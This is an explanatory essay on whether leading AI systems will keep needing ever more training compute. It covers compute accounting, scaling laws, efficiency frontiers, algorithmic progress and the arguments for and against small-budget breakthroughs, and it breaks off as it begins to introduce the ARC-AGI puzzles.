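# Will the best AI systems keep needing large-scale compute, and what do efficiency frontiers tell us?

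## What the question asks, and how compute and efficiency are measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Record-setting models, in language and in games such as Go, have mostly used a great deal of it, and usually more than previous record-holders. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, meaning those at or near the best general performance of their time. This is a total increase of roughly 10,000 times.

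Reaching any given level of performance takes less and less compute over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a measured 44-fold drop between 2012 and 2019 in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012. Such reductions come from better network designs and training procedures.

The two trends are compatible because developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build stronger models rather than to reduce compute. People disagree about where this leads. Some expect the best systems to keep needing the most compute. Others think somebody with a modest budget could find a method good enough to build a top system. A third view combines parts of both, holding that new methods emerge from experiments that use little compute but show their full value only at scale.

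### Holding a record, matching one, finding a method

Some of this dispute comes from people using the same words to ask different questions. "How much compute does the best AI need?" can mean how much a developer needs to have the best system at a given date. The answer then depends on what rivals spend and know, so an amount of compute that was ample in 2023 may be far too little in 2026.

The question can also be about how much compute it takes to match a past result, such as a chess rating or the exam score of a model from two years ago. Because that result doesn't change, the compute needed to match it falls whenever methods improve. Or the question can be about how much compute it takes to discover a new method. That compute goes into experiments, including failed ones, and the total need not have a fixed relation to the size of the best resulting model. When a small company matches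 last year's leading model, it provides evidence about the compute needed to match a past result, though commentators often treat it as evidence about what it takes to set a new record.

An example with invented numbers shows how the answers fit together. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for any fixed result to a third each year, while the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year. After two years, matching the old record takes a ninth of the compute it originally did. The leader now has 25 times as much compute, which with the better methods is equivalent to 225 times the original amount. A developer still using the original amount gets nine times as much out of it but remains 25 times behind the leader. To draw level, that developer would need a method 25 times as efficient as the leader's, and would need to stop the leader from copying it. A more efficient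 method can therefore take the record only if its advantage exceeds the gap in compute, and only for as long as the leader doesn't have it.

### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. (FLOP/s, which looks similar, is a speed: operations per second.) For a language model there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

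Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Many current models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

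Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip the industry uses as a yardstick, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s for AI training. Real training runs achieve perhaps 30 per cent of that. At that rate, a training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, which is a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips and costs about $11 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Developers seldom disclose training compute, so published figures deserve some caution. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart built on Epoch AI's database, gives the definition behind most of them. These figures cover both pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text, and later fine-tuning. They are not adjusted for numerical precision, so an operation on an 8-bit number counts the same as one on a more precise 16-bit number, although chips process 8-bit numbers faster.

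Where a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI estimates some models' compute from their parameter count and dataset size, using the rule above. For others, including Claude 3 Opus, it has inferred compute from benchmark scores. The benchmark-based estimates are reasonable for filling gaps in a database, but they already assume that performance follows compute, so anyone testing that relationship has to leave them out.

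### Experiments and inference

The compute figure people quote for a model usually describes its final training run. Developers also use experiment compute, for trials before and around that run, and inference compute, for running the trained model.

Experiments account for most research compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of released models made up 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from stock-market filings, estimated the cost of the final runs from what is known of each model, and arrived at shares of 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because a single model of uncertain cost, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40 per cent of the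 company's training total; without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12 per cent. These are all shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the operations performed is probably somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

The other nine-tenths of the spending includes trial runs at various scales, unreleased models, and the generation of artificial training data. A developer who is matching an earlier result rather than discovering it can skip much of this by learning what worked. The follower may also train on the outputs of a stronger model, a practice known as distillation, and the follower's compute figure then leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model.

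OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research and development half, they used about a twentieth of the company's compute. More inference compute also improves performance with no change to training, as when a language model reasons at length before it answers or a game program searches more positions before it moves. Two systems with equal training compute can therefore score quite differently, so a fair comparison has to report both training and inference compute.

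### Scaling laws and the efficiency frontier

Comparing methods requires a measure of performance that changes smoothly with compute. For language models, this is usually pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. This number of tokens is called the perplexity, so loss is also called log-perplexity.

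Loss tends to follow a regular curve as compute grows. Researchers call the fitted curve a scaling law, and a common form is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

where C is training compute and L is the loss. E is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because no reader could predict text perfectly. The rest, aC^(−b), is the part that compute can remove. The constant a sets how large that part is, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks. If b is 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the removable loss, and halving it takes about 1,000 times the compute. This is why developers think about compute in multiples of ten, and why a method that changes b even slightly can matter so much.

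Each training method has its own curve, which shows the loss it reaches at each compute budget. The efficiency frontier is the lower edge of all the known curves plotted together, or the lowest loss that any known method reaches at each budget. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves of this kind in their experiments, after subtracting an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss. They used only the best runs at each budget, from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

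The standard measure of the distance between two curves is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. With a gain of 2, the new method reaches the same loss with half the compute (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function, f(C), because it can vary with the compute budget. The new method with compute C/f(C) does as well as the old one with compute C.

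Two made-up methods with the same floor show why that matters. At 10^20 FLOP, the old method's removable loss is 1.0, with b = 0.10. The new method's is 1.2, but it falls faster as compute grows, with b = 0.12. At this scale the new method looks like a failure, because it would need 4.6 times as much compute to match the old one. The curves cross near 10^24 FLOP. At 10^26, the new method needs only about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP to match the old one, a compute-equivalent gain of 2.2, and the gain keeps growing with more compute. The efficiency frontier follows the old method up to the crossing and the new one beyond it. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every budget, and a small experiment would be enough to measure it.

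An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the compute budget. How common such improvements are is an empirical question, and much depends on the answer, including whether people tracking the frontier could identify methods worth scaling while testing them still takes little compute.

The chart also helps separate the different questions. The record at any date is the lowest point anyone has reached, at any amount of compute. The compute now needed to match a fixed result is where the current frontier crosses a horizontal line at that level, and a crossing further to the left means less compute. The chart doesn't show the compute needed for discovery, because each point shows only the compute used in one run and leaves out the experiments that led to it.

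As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss also does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful outcomes such as a correct solution to a problem. That stage has become important. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. A frontier drawn in pretraining loss would miss much of that difference. The frontier can instead be drawn in benchmark scores or playing strength, but the curve is less regular.

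### The present scale of frontier compute

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Our World in Data, which reports the figure, says that about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading models. The growth rate of training compute is better established than the figure for any single model. Epoch AI estimates it at fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold.

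Not every system near the top needs a training run of that size. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that these included some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, notes that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models. Even so, systems in the leading group seem to differ in training compute by roughly a factor of ten.

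Whether 10^26 FLOP counts as "little compute" depends on the date. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to have passed that mark was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Less than two years later, 10^26 FLOP is about a ninth of the largest estimate.

The world has much more AI hardware than any one training run uses. Epoch AI estimates that global AI computing capacity had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips by January 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Five American developers together used about 6 million of these at the end of 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's central estimates. OpenAI (1.7 million) and Google DeepMind (1.6 million) used the most. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million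 H100 equivalents. At 30 per cent of peak speed, it could repeat all of GPT-6 Astra's estimated training in about three and a half weeks.

Computing capacity is growing quickly, though more slowly than training runs have grown. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year while new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest runs must take up a rising share of the world's chips, last longer, or use chips more efficiently. Developers have room to do all three for now, because final training runs use so little of their computing capacity.

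## The case that the best systems will keep needing the most compute

Developers pay for larger training runs because they expect more compute to keep producing better systems. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, described this idea in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and in February 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still held it.

### The bitter lesson

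The best-known historical argument for this view comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back on 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

Sutton's argument starts from the falling price of computation. Over the few years of a typical project, researchers tend to treat the computation available to them as fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people already know about the problem. This works at first, but after a while the gains stop, and the built-in knowledge has made the program more complicated and less able to use additional computation. Meanwhile, computation has become much cheaper, and someone with a simpler method overtakes the researchers who built that knowledge in. Sutton names two kinds of method that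 seem able to use any amount of computation: learning, and search, which examines many possible moves or solutions.

He gives four cases. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that searched for edges and simple shapes.

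Sutton's claim is about kinds of method over long periods, during which computation gets cheaper for everyone. It doesn't follow that whoever has the most compute in a given year will have the best system. If two developers both rely on search and learning, the one with less compute may use them better. Sutton also chose well-known successes, so his cases don't show how often people scaled up a general method and failed. The stronger view, that the most compute produces the best system, needs evidence that a single method keeps improving reliably as its compute grows.

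### The scaling hypothesis

For many people, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, provided that evidence. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could learn new tasks, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) admitted having expected the gains from size to fade at around 100 billion parameters, but took GPT-3 as support for a "strong scaling hypothesis". The hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge without anyone designing it. Branwen contrasted this with a weak version, attributed to DeepMind, in which models must also be very large but researchers still have to invent the parts one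 by one.

Behind the essay was a regularity that Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues had reported earlier that year in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's loss follows a scaling law in model size and in the amount of data, as well as in compute. GPT-3 and its smaller versions continued the pattern, with a fitted curve of

L(C) = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

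where C is in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. On this curve, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10 per cent, and halving the loss takes nearly 2 million times the compute. The formula has no floor, so it must fail eventually. Within its range, though, it gave developers a way to know roughly what loss a much larger model would reach before they paid for it.

Because the improvement is so slow, the argument for scale also depends on small reductions in loss being valuable. Branwen reasoned that a model learns the easy regularities first. Learning letter frequencies and spelling reduces the loss a lot. Learning to use "he" and "she" correctly reduces it by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistakes, and errors of logic affect the average even less. Most of what people would call reasoning may therefore come with the last small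 reductions. Branwen calculated that 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to about 1.24, but didn't know what abilities that would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

The essay's answer on cost was that it is "easier to make something efficient after it exists than before". If so, we should expect efficient systems to keep matching old records even if every new record takes more compute.

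### Computing power in other fields

A similar pattern appears well beyond language models. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a line to each field's data.

| Field | Gain with ten times the computing power | Variation in performance explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
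| Chess | 242 Elo rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Drilling success higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

In each field, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a roughly constant gain, so steady progress took exponential growth in computing power. In chess, that gain was about half the difference between a master and a grandmaster.

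The percentages probably overstate what compute did by itself. Algorithms improved over the same decades, and a fit of this kind attributes to compute the effects of anything else that improved alongside it. Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. They also cite a finding that a modern chess program running on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, which is hard to reconcile with only 12 per cent of progress coming from other sources. The protein result is based on five models, and the oil result on one company, after the researchers excluded three others for thin or doubtful data.

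Experiments by engineers in each field provide evidence that compute causes the gains. The US weather agency, for example, can test whether a forecast improves when its computers run for longer. Such tests show that more compute helps, but not how much of the past gains came from it.

The chess data also provide slight evidence that people may stop paying for record performance. The cost of the hardware behind leading programs peaked around Kasparov's 1996 and 1997 matches, then fell as developers came to prefer cheaper systems.

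### Who gains most from a better method

The prediction that developers with the most compute will lead rests on arithmetic rather than on this history. An efficiency gain multiplies whatever compute a developer already has. If everyone adopts a better method, a developer with ten times a rival's compute still has ten times as much effective compute (actual compute multiplied by efficiency). The larger developer can therefore set a new record, even though the smaller one may reach the old one.

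This argument holds only if the leader also gets the method and the method works about as well at the leader's scale as at the follower's. Methods spread through publications, researchers changing jobs and independent rediscovery, but a small developer with a large enough advantage could be ahead until its method spreads.

The case also requires that more compute keep improving performance. Under a scaling law with a floor, the leader always has the lower loss, but its lead shrinks. With an exponent of 0.1, a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 0.2 when the follower's loss is 1.0 above the floor, and only 0.1 once the effective compute of both has grown 1,000-fold. Whether anyone would notice such a small lead depends on whether Branwen was right about the last small reductions in loss.

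The leader must also be able to use its compute, which requires money, chips, electricity, data, and software that can keep tens of thousands of processors working on one model.

### Testing for "secret sauce"

The developer with the most compute would lose its advantage if a rival had private techniques worth more than the extra compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for such techniques in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and calculated its training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens.

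They then converted the scores to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) and used a regression to split each into four parts. The first part reflects compute. The second reflects progress that all developers shared by the time of release. The third reflects the developer's "secret sauce", meaning better data, private training techniques, or a stronger model to learn from. The rest is specific to the model. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a score from 50 to 69 per cent.

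Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the performance of the best models to compute. They put its share at 77 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest period of their data, and 88 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the latest. After a correction for guessing, Llama 2 scored 30 per cent and GPT-4.5 scored 85 per cent, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. A 5,000-fold increase in compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and developer-specific technique 0.3. The remaining, model-specific part was negative, because GPT-4.5 compared less well with OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 did with Meta's.

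The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. The paper puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. That looks too high, since Epoch AI later listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. If the true figure is a tenth of the paper's, compute contributed about 2.1 of the 2.5, still most of the rise. However, among the larger models of major developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47. Applying that rate as well would cut the contribution to about 1.3, or half the rise. This probably overcorrects, because exaggerated compute figures would make the returns to compute look weaker. Llama 2 70B is also an odd starting point, because OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, so the real frontier moved less over the period than this comparison implies.

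Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the most speculative compute estimates, and compute remained the largest source of frontier progress. The same was true on a mathematics benchmark, where developer-specific technique mattered somewhat more. They left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on inference compute. Including them made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute, though it was still the largest factor.

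Technique mattered much more away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and developer-specific technique explained between 14 and 34 per cent, depending on which models were included. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold, with shared progress and private technique contributing about equally.

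Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers' models, and DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Even after the researchers adjusted for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency matched models at the 10th percentile that used 41 times as much compute. Small models account for some of this spread, and so may models trained with help from a stronger model, whose compute the figures omit. Still, differences of this size mean that a tenfold lead in compute doesn't guarantee the best model. Compute explains the frontier so well in this study partly because it grew so much more than anything else did.

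### Forecasts that scaling would stall

The main objection to this view has been that scaling would soon become too expensive or stop paying for itself. Two reports from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the objection specific enough to check.

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) began with OpenAI's observation that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. At the prices of the time, a run that kept to this trend would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion), and by June 2026 more than the GDP of the United States. Falling hardware prices would delay these dates by less than a year. Chips would also run out, because by the end of 2025 a single model would need every processor in every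 data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser also worried that communication between processors would become a bottleneck. They expected the trend to break within two to three years, and "certainly well before 2026".

They were right that growth would slow. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing about 11.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI puts actual growth since 2020 at about fivefold a year. On the old trend, the largest training run would have reached roughly 9 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2021, but the first model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP came out in February 2025. By September 2026, the trend would have required a training run using about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's.

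Lohn and Musser underestimated how far compute could grow at the slower rate. They expected future progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute, and advised governments to invest in talent rather than simply outspend rivals on computing power. They estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 processors running for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they thought a nation-state could afford. That training run would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, which was trained by a company, is estimated to have used more than twice as much.

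The difficulty of coordinating processors did not stop the growth either. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta had enough capacity for 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

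The second report, Lohn's *Scaling AI* (2023), concentrated on diminishing returns. Lohn took OpenAI's published curve for how well its models solved a set of programming problems and converted the compute into dollars, assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million. A $10 million model would solve about 64 per cent of the problems, a $100 million model 74 per cent, and a trillion-dollar model only about 91 per cent. Yet people had already adapted GPT-4 in inventive ways to reach 94.4 per cent on the full benchmark. Lohn also saw signs that companies were becoming reluctant to spend more. Growth in the largest training runs had slowed, the time between GPT releases was getting longer, and users of a popular model repository mostly downloaded small models.

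The reluctance didn't last. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The case for scaling had included diminishing returns since Kaplan and colleagues published their curves, so the disagreement was over whether people would keep paying for smaller improvements. Pass rates on a fixed test also understate those improvements. Going from 74 to 91 per cent removes about two-thirds of the failures, and the improved model may also solve harder problems that the test doesn't include.

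Lohn was right that ingenuity could achieve what scaling alone could not. On his curve, reaching 94.4 per cent by scaling alone would have cost over a quadrillion dollars. But he also expected the same adaptations to improve a larger model further, in which case the developer with the most compute benefits from the ingenuity too.

Cost and supply remain constraints. Amodei said Anthropic was spending less aggressively than some of its rivals because even a slight miscalculation could sink the company (Fortune, 2026). By taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, the leading developers have so far expanded faster than the total supply. Epoch AI expects that once they use most of the supply, their growth will depend on total chip production. Speeding that up would require dramatic economic changes, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

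Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but runs can't keep getting longer for long either. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and projects that frontier models will reach that limit around 2027. If growth slows for these reasons, the developer with the most chips can still train the largest model, but rivals whose compute is still growing could catch up.

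## The case that a breakthrough with little compute could reach the top

A developer with less compute could also overtake the leader by finding a much more efficient method. At the prices used earlier, $2 million pays for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP, so a developer with that budget would currently need a method roughly 900 times as efficient as OpenAI's to match GPT-6 Astra.

People who think a breakthrough with little compute could reach the top point to the history of the field, the human brain, and the diminishing returns on compute. Some also point to a few tiny networks that did surprisingly well on puzzles in 2025.

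### Landmark ideas on a few chips

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which so far only does research. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was going back to research, "just with big computers".

Sutskever's evidence was that famous ideas had needed little hardware. AlexNet took two GPUs, the graphics chips researchers use to train neural networks. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most language models since, took between 8 and 64 GPUs from 2017, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's. He said that people in the 1990s had good ideas but could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone, whereas now many companies have enough compute to test an idea and good ideas are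 scarcer.

Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies spend much of their money on inference and divide their research among many projects, so the difference in compute for any one new idea is smaller than it looks.

The transformer is a good example for his case. Its inventors at Google beat the best translation systems of 2017, and held the record for a while, after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs, with a small fraction of the compute used to train the rival systems. AlexNet is a weaker example, because two GPUs was a lot in 2012, and OpenAI's series of the largest training runs starts with it. Both examples are also picked with hindsight. We remember the ideas that kept working at larger scale, but nobody has a list of those that looked just as good on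 eight GPUs and then failed.

Patel's main reply was that the transformer became the standard design only because people validated it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed, and accepted that much more compute helps in building the very best system, especially when everyone is using the same approach. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

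Sutskever's argument is therefore mostly about the compute needed for discovery. To stay at the top, a small group would also have to keep others from scaling up what it found, and he doesn't expect any group to manage that for long. He thinks a new kind of system would at least show rivals that something different was possible, and that they would then try to work out how. The transformer's inventors made copying easier by publishing the design. Three years later, OpenAI used it for GPT-3, with more than 10,000 times the compute Google had used for its largest translation model.

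### The brain as proof of possibility

The human brain is the best evidence that much more efficient learning is possible. It uses about 20 watts, and people learn many things from far less data than language models need. In his "Foom & Doom" posts (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that much of human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. He expects an AI built on it to need far less compute than today's language models. A small team might then be able to build one, a possibility he calls "brain in a box in a basement".

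How much computation the brain does is uncertain. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, bases one estimate on signals between neurons. About 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and imitating the effect of each might take 1 to 100 operations. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of one H100, was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. Byrnes favours the lower half of the range.

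But these figures are for running an adult brain, and learning takes additional computation. With a language model, you can't infer how much computation training took from how much the finished model uses. The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, but its training took 6 × 10^24, or 30 trillion times as many.

We can roughly estimate how much compute a person uses to learn by adding up the brain's computation from birth. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s the total is about 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith's full range gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Even the top of that range is about a ninth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, which suggests that current methods are far from the best possible.

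One objection is that evolution did much of the learning beforehand. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution had no time to prepare us for those. He takes this as a sign that people have a better general way of learning. The human genome also holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to store what an adult knows. It could still hold a very good learning algorithm, but evolution may have needed an enormous amount of trial and error to find it. Sutskever also worries that neurons may do more computation than people think.

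So the brain is good evidence that an efficient learner can exist, but not that researchers can find one with little compute. Whoever found one also might not stay ahead. If 10^24 FLOP were enough to train a system that learns like a person, a developer with 10^27 FLOP could train a thousand such systems in different subjects, or one much larger system. Sutskever himself thinks a continent-sized cluster of such systems could be extremely powerful.

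Byrnes expects that turning a system that looks unimpressive into one that far exceeds people would take very little further research, so its makers could be well ahead before anyone thought to copy them. The case depends heavily on whether he is right, and past advances are limited evidence. The transformer took three years to get from translation to GPT-3, but Byrnes thinks the missing algorithm is a different kind of thing.

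### Diminishing returns

A small developer might not need to match the leader's compute if the leader's extra compute improved its models very little. Sara Hooker, who used to lead the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Part of her case is that new small models often beat old large ones. But beating an old model doesn't mean matching the current leader, which can use the improved methods too.

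Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, made the argument from diminishing returns precise. They compared a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on training every year, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both follow the same scaling law:

L(C) = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is effective compute, and $1,000 initially buys 10^20 FLOP. Hardware gets 1.4 times as cheap each year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year without any extra spending. The leader's grows 14-fold. The difference in loss after t years is

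gap(t) = 1070 × [(3.9^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)]

At first the gap widens, because the leader moves down the curve faster. Then it narrows, because the leader has little removable loss left while the meek developer still has plenty. With these numbers, the formula gives:

| Years | Leader's training budget | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 (the peak) | $70,000 | 0.20 |
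| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The timing depends on the exponent. With the flatter curve that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the gap peaks only after about ten years.

Convergence requires performance to have a limit, here the loss floor of 1.7. It also requires the meek developer to keep benefiting from better chips and algorithms, which in practice other people have to develop and share. Even then, the meek developer gets close to the top but never reaches it.

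One way to judge how much the remaining gap matters is to calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell, with 95 per cent confidence, which of two models predicts it better. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap is largest and 30 after ten years, so the leader's advantage would still show within a couple of sentences. A person would probably need far more text to notice it.

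Their real-world evidence was mixed. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best had come close to the best models overall on MMLU-Pro. But that price range limits only the cost of running a model, and the developer may have spent a great deal on training it. When they instead used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap to the best models seemed constant or growing.

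They also doubted that the model would hold for reinforcement learning, or for competitive games, where a small advantage can decide who wins. Three of them returned to the problem with others in 2026. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, asked which measures of performance converge. Let P(C) be performance at effective compute C, and let the meek developer's compute grow by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b. The two converge if

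P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0) → 0 as t grows

where C0 is the compute both start with. They proved that this happens for every measure with an upper limit, since both developers eventually approach it. A measure without a limit converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, provided its growth is reasonably regular. Taking one logarithm turns the two amounts of compute into roughly t log b and t log a, which still move apart. Taking a second leaves a constant gap of log(log b / log a), so log log C is the boundary.

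Few of the unlimited measures people care about grow that slowly. At the rate in the chess data described earlier, a leader whose spending grew 3.6-fold a year would pull another 134 Elo points ahead of the meek developer every year. But extra compute stopped mattering long ago for anyone who only wants to beat people at chess, because a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion.

Two AI systems can also converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose one AI agent gets 99 per cent of the steps in a job right and another gets 99.9 per cent. If every step has to succeed, the first has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps, and the second has an even chance of finishing one of about 690 steps. As both agents' per-step accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the gap in accuracy shrinks towards zero, but the gap in the length of job they can finish can keep growing.

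Diminishing returns therefore give small developers a good chance of doing well enough at tasks with a natural limit, but don't give them the best result. Fogelson and colleagues point out that even a tiny advantage is worth having in a winner-takes-all contest, and in their model the leader always has one.

### Tiny networks on puzzles

The most striking experimental results for this view came from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, each puzzle has two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025.

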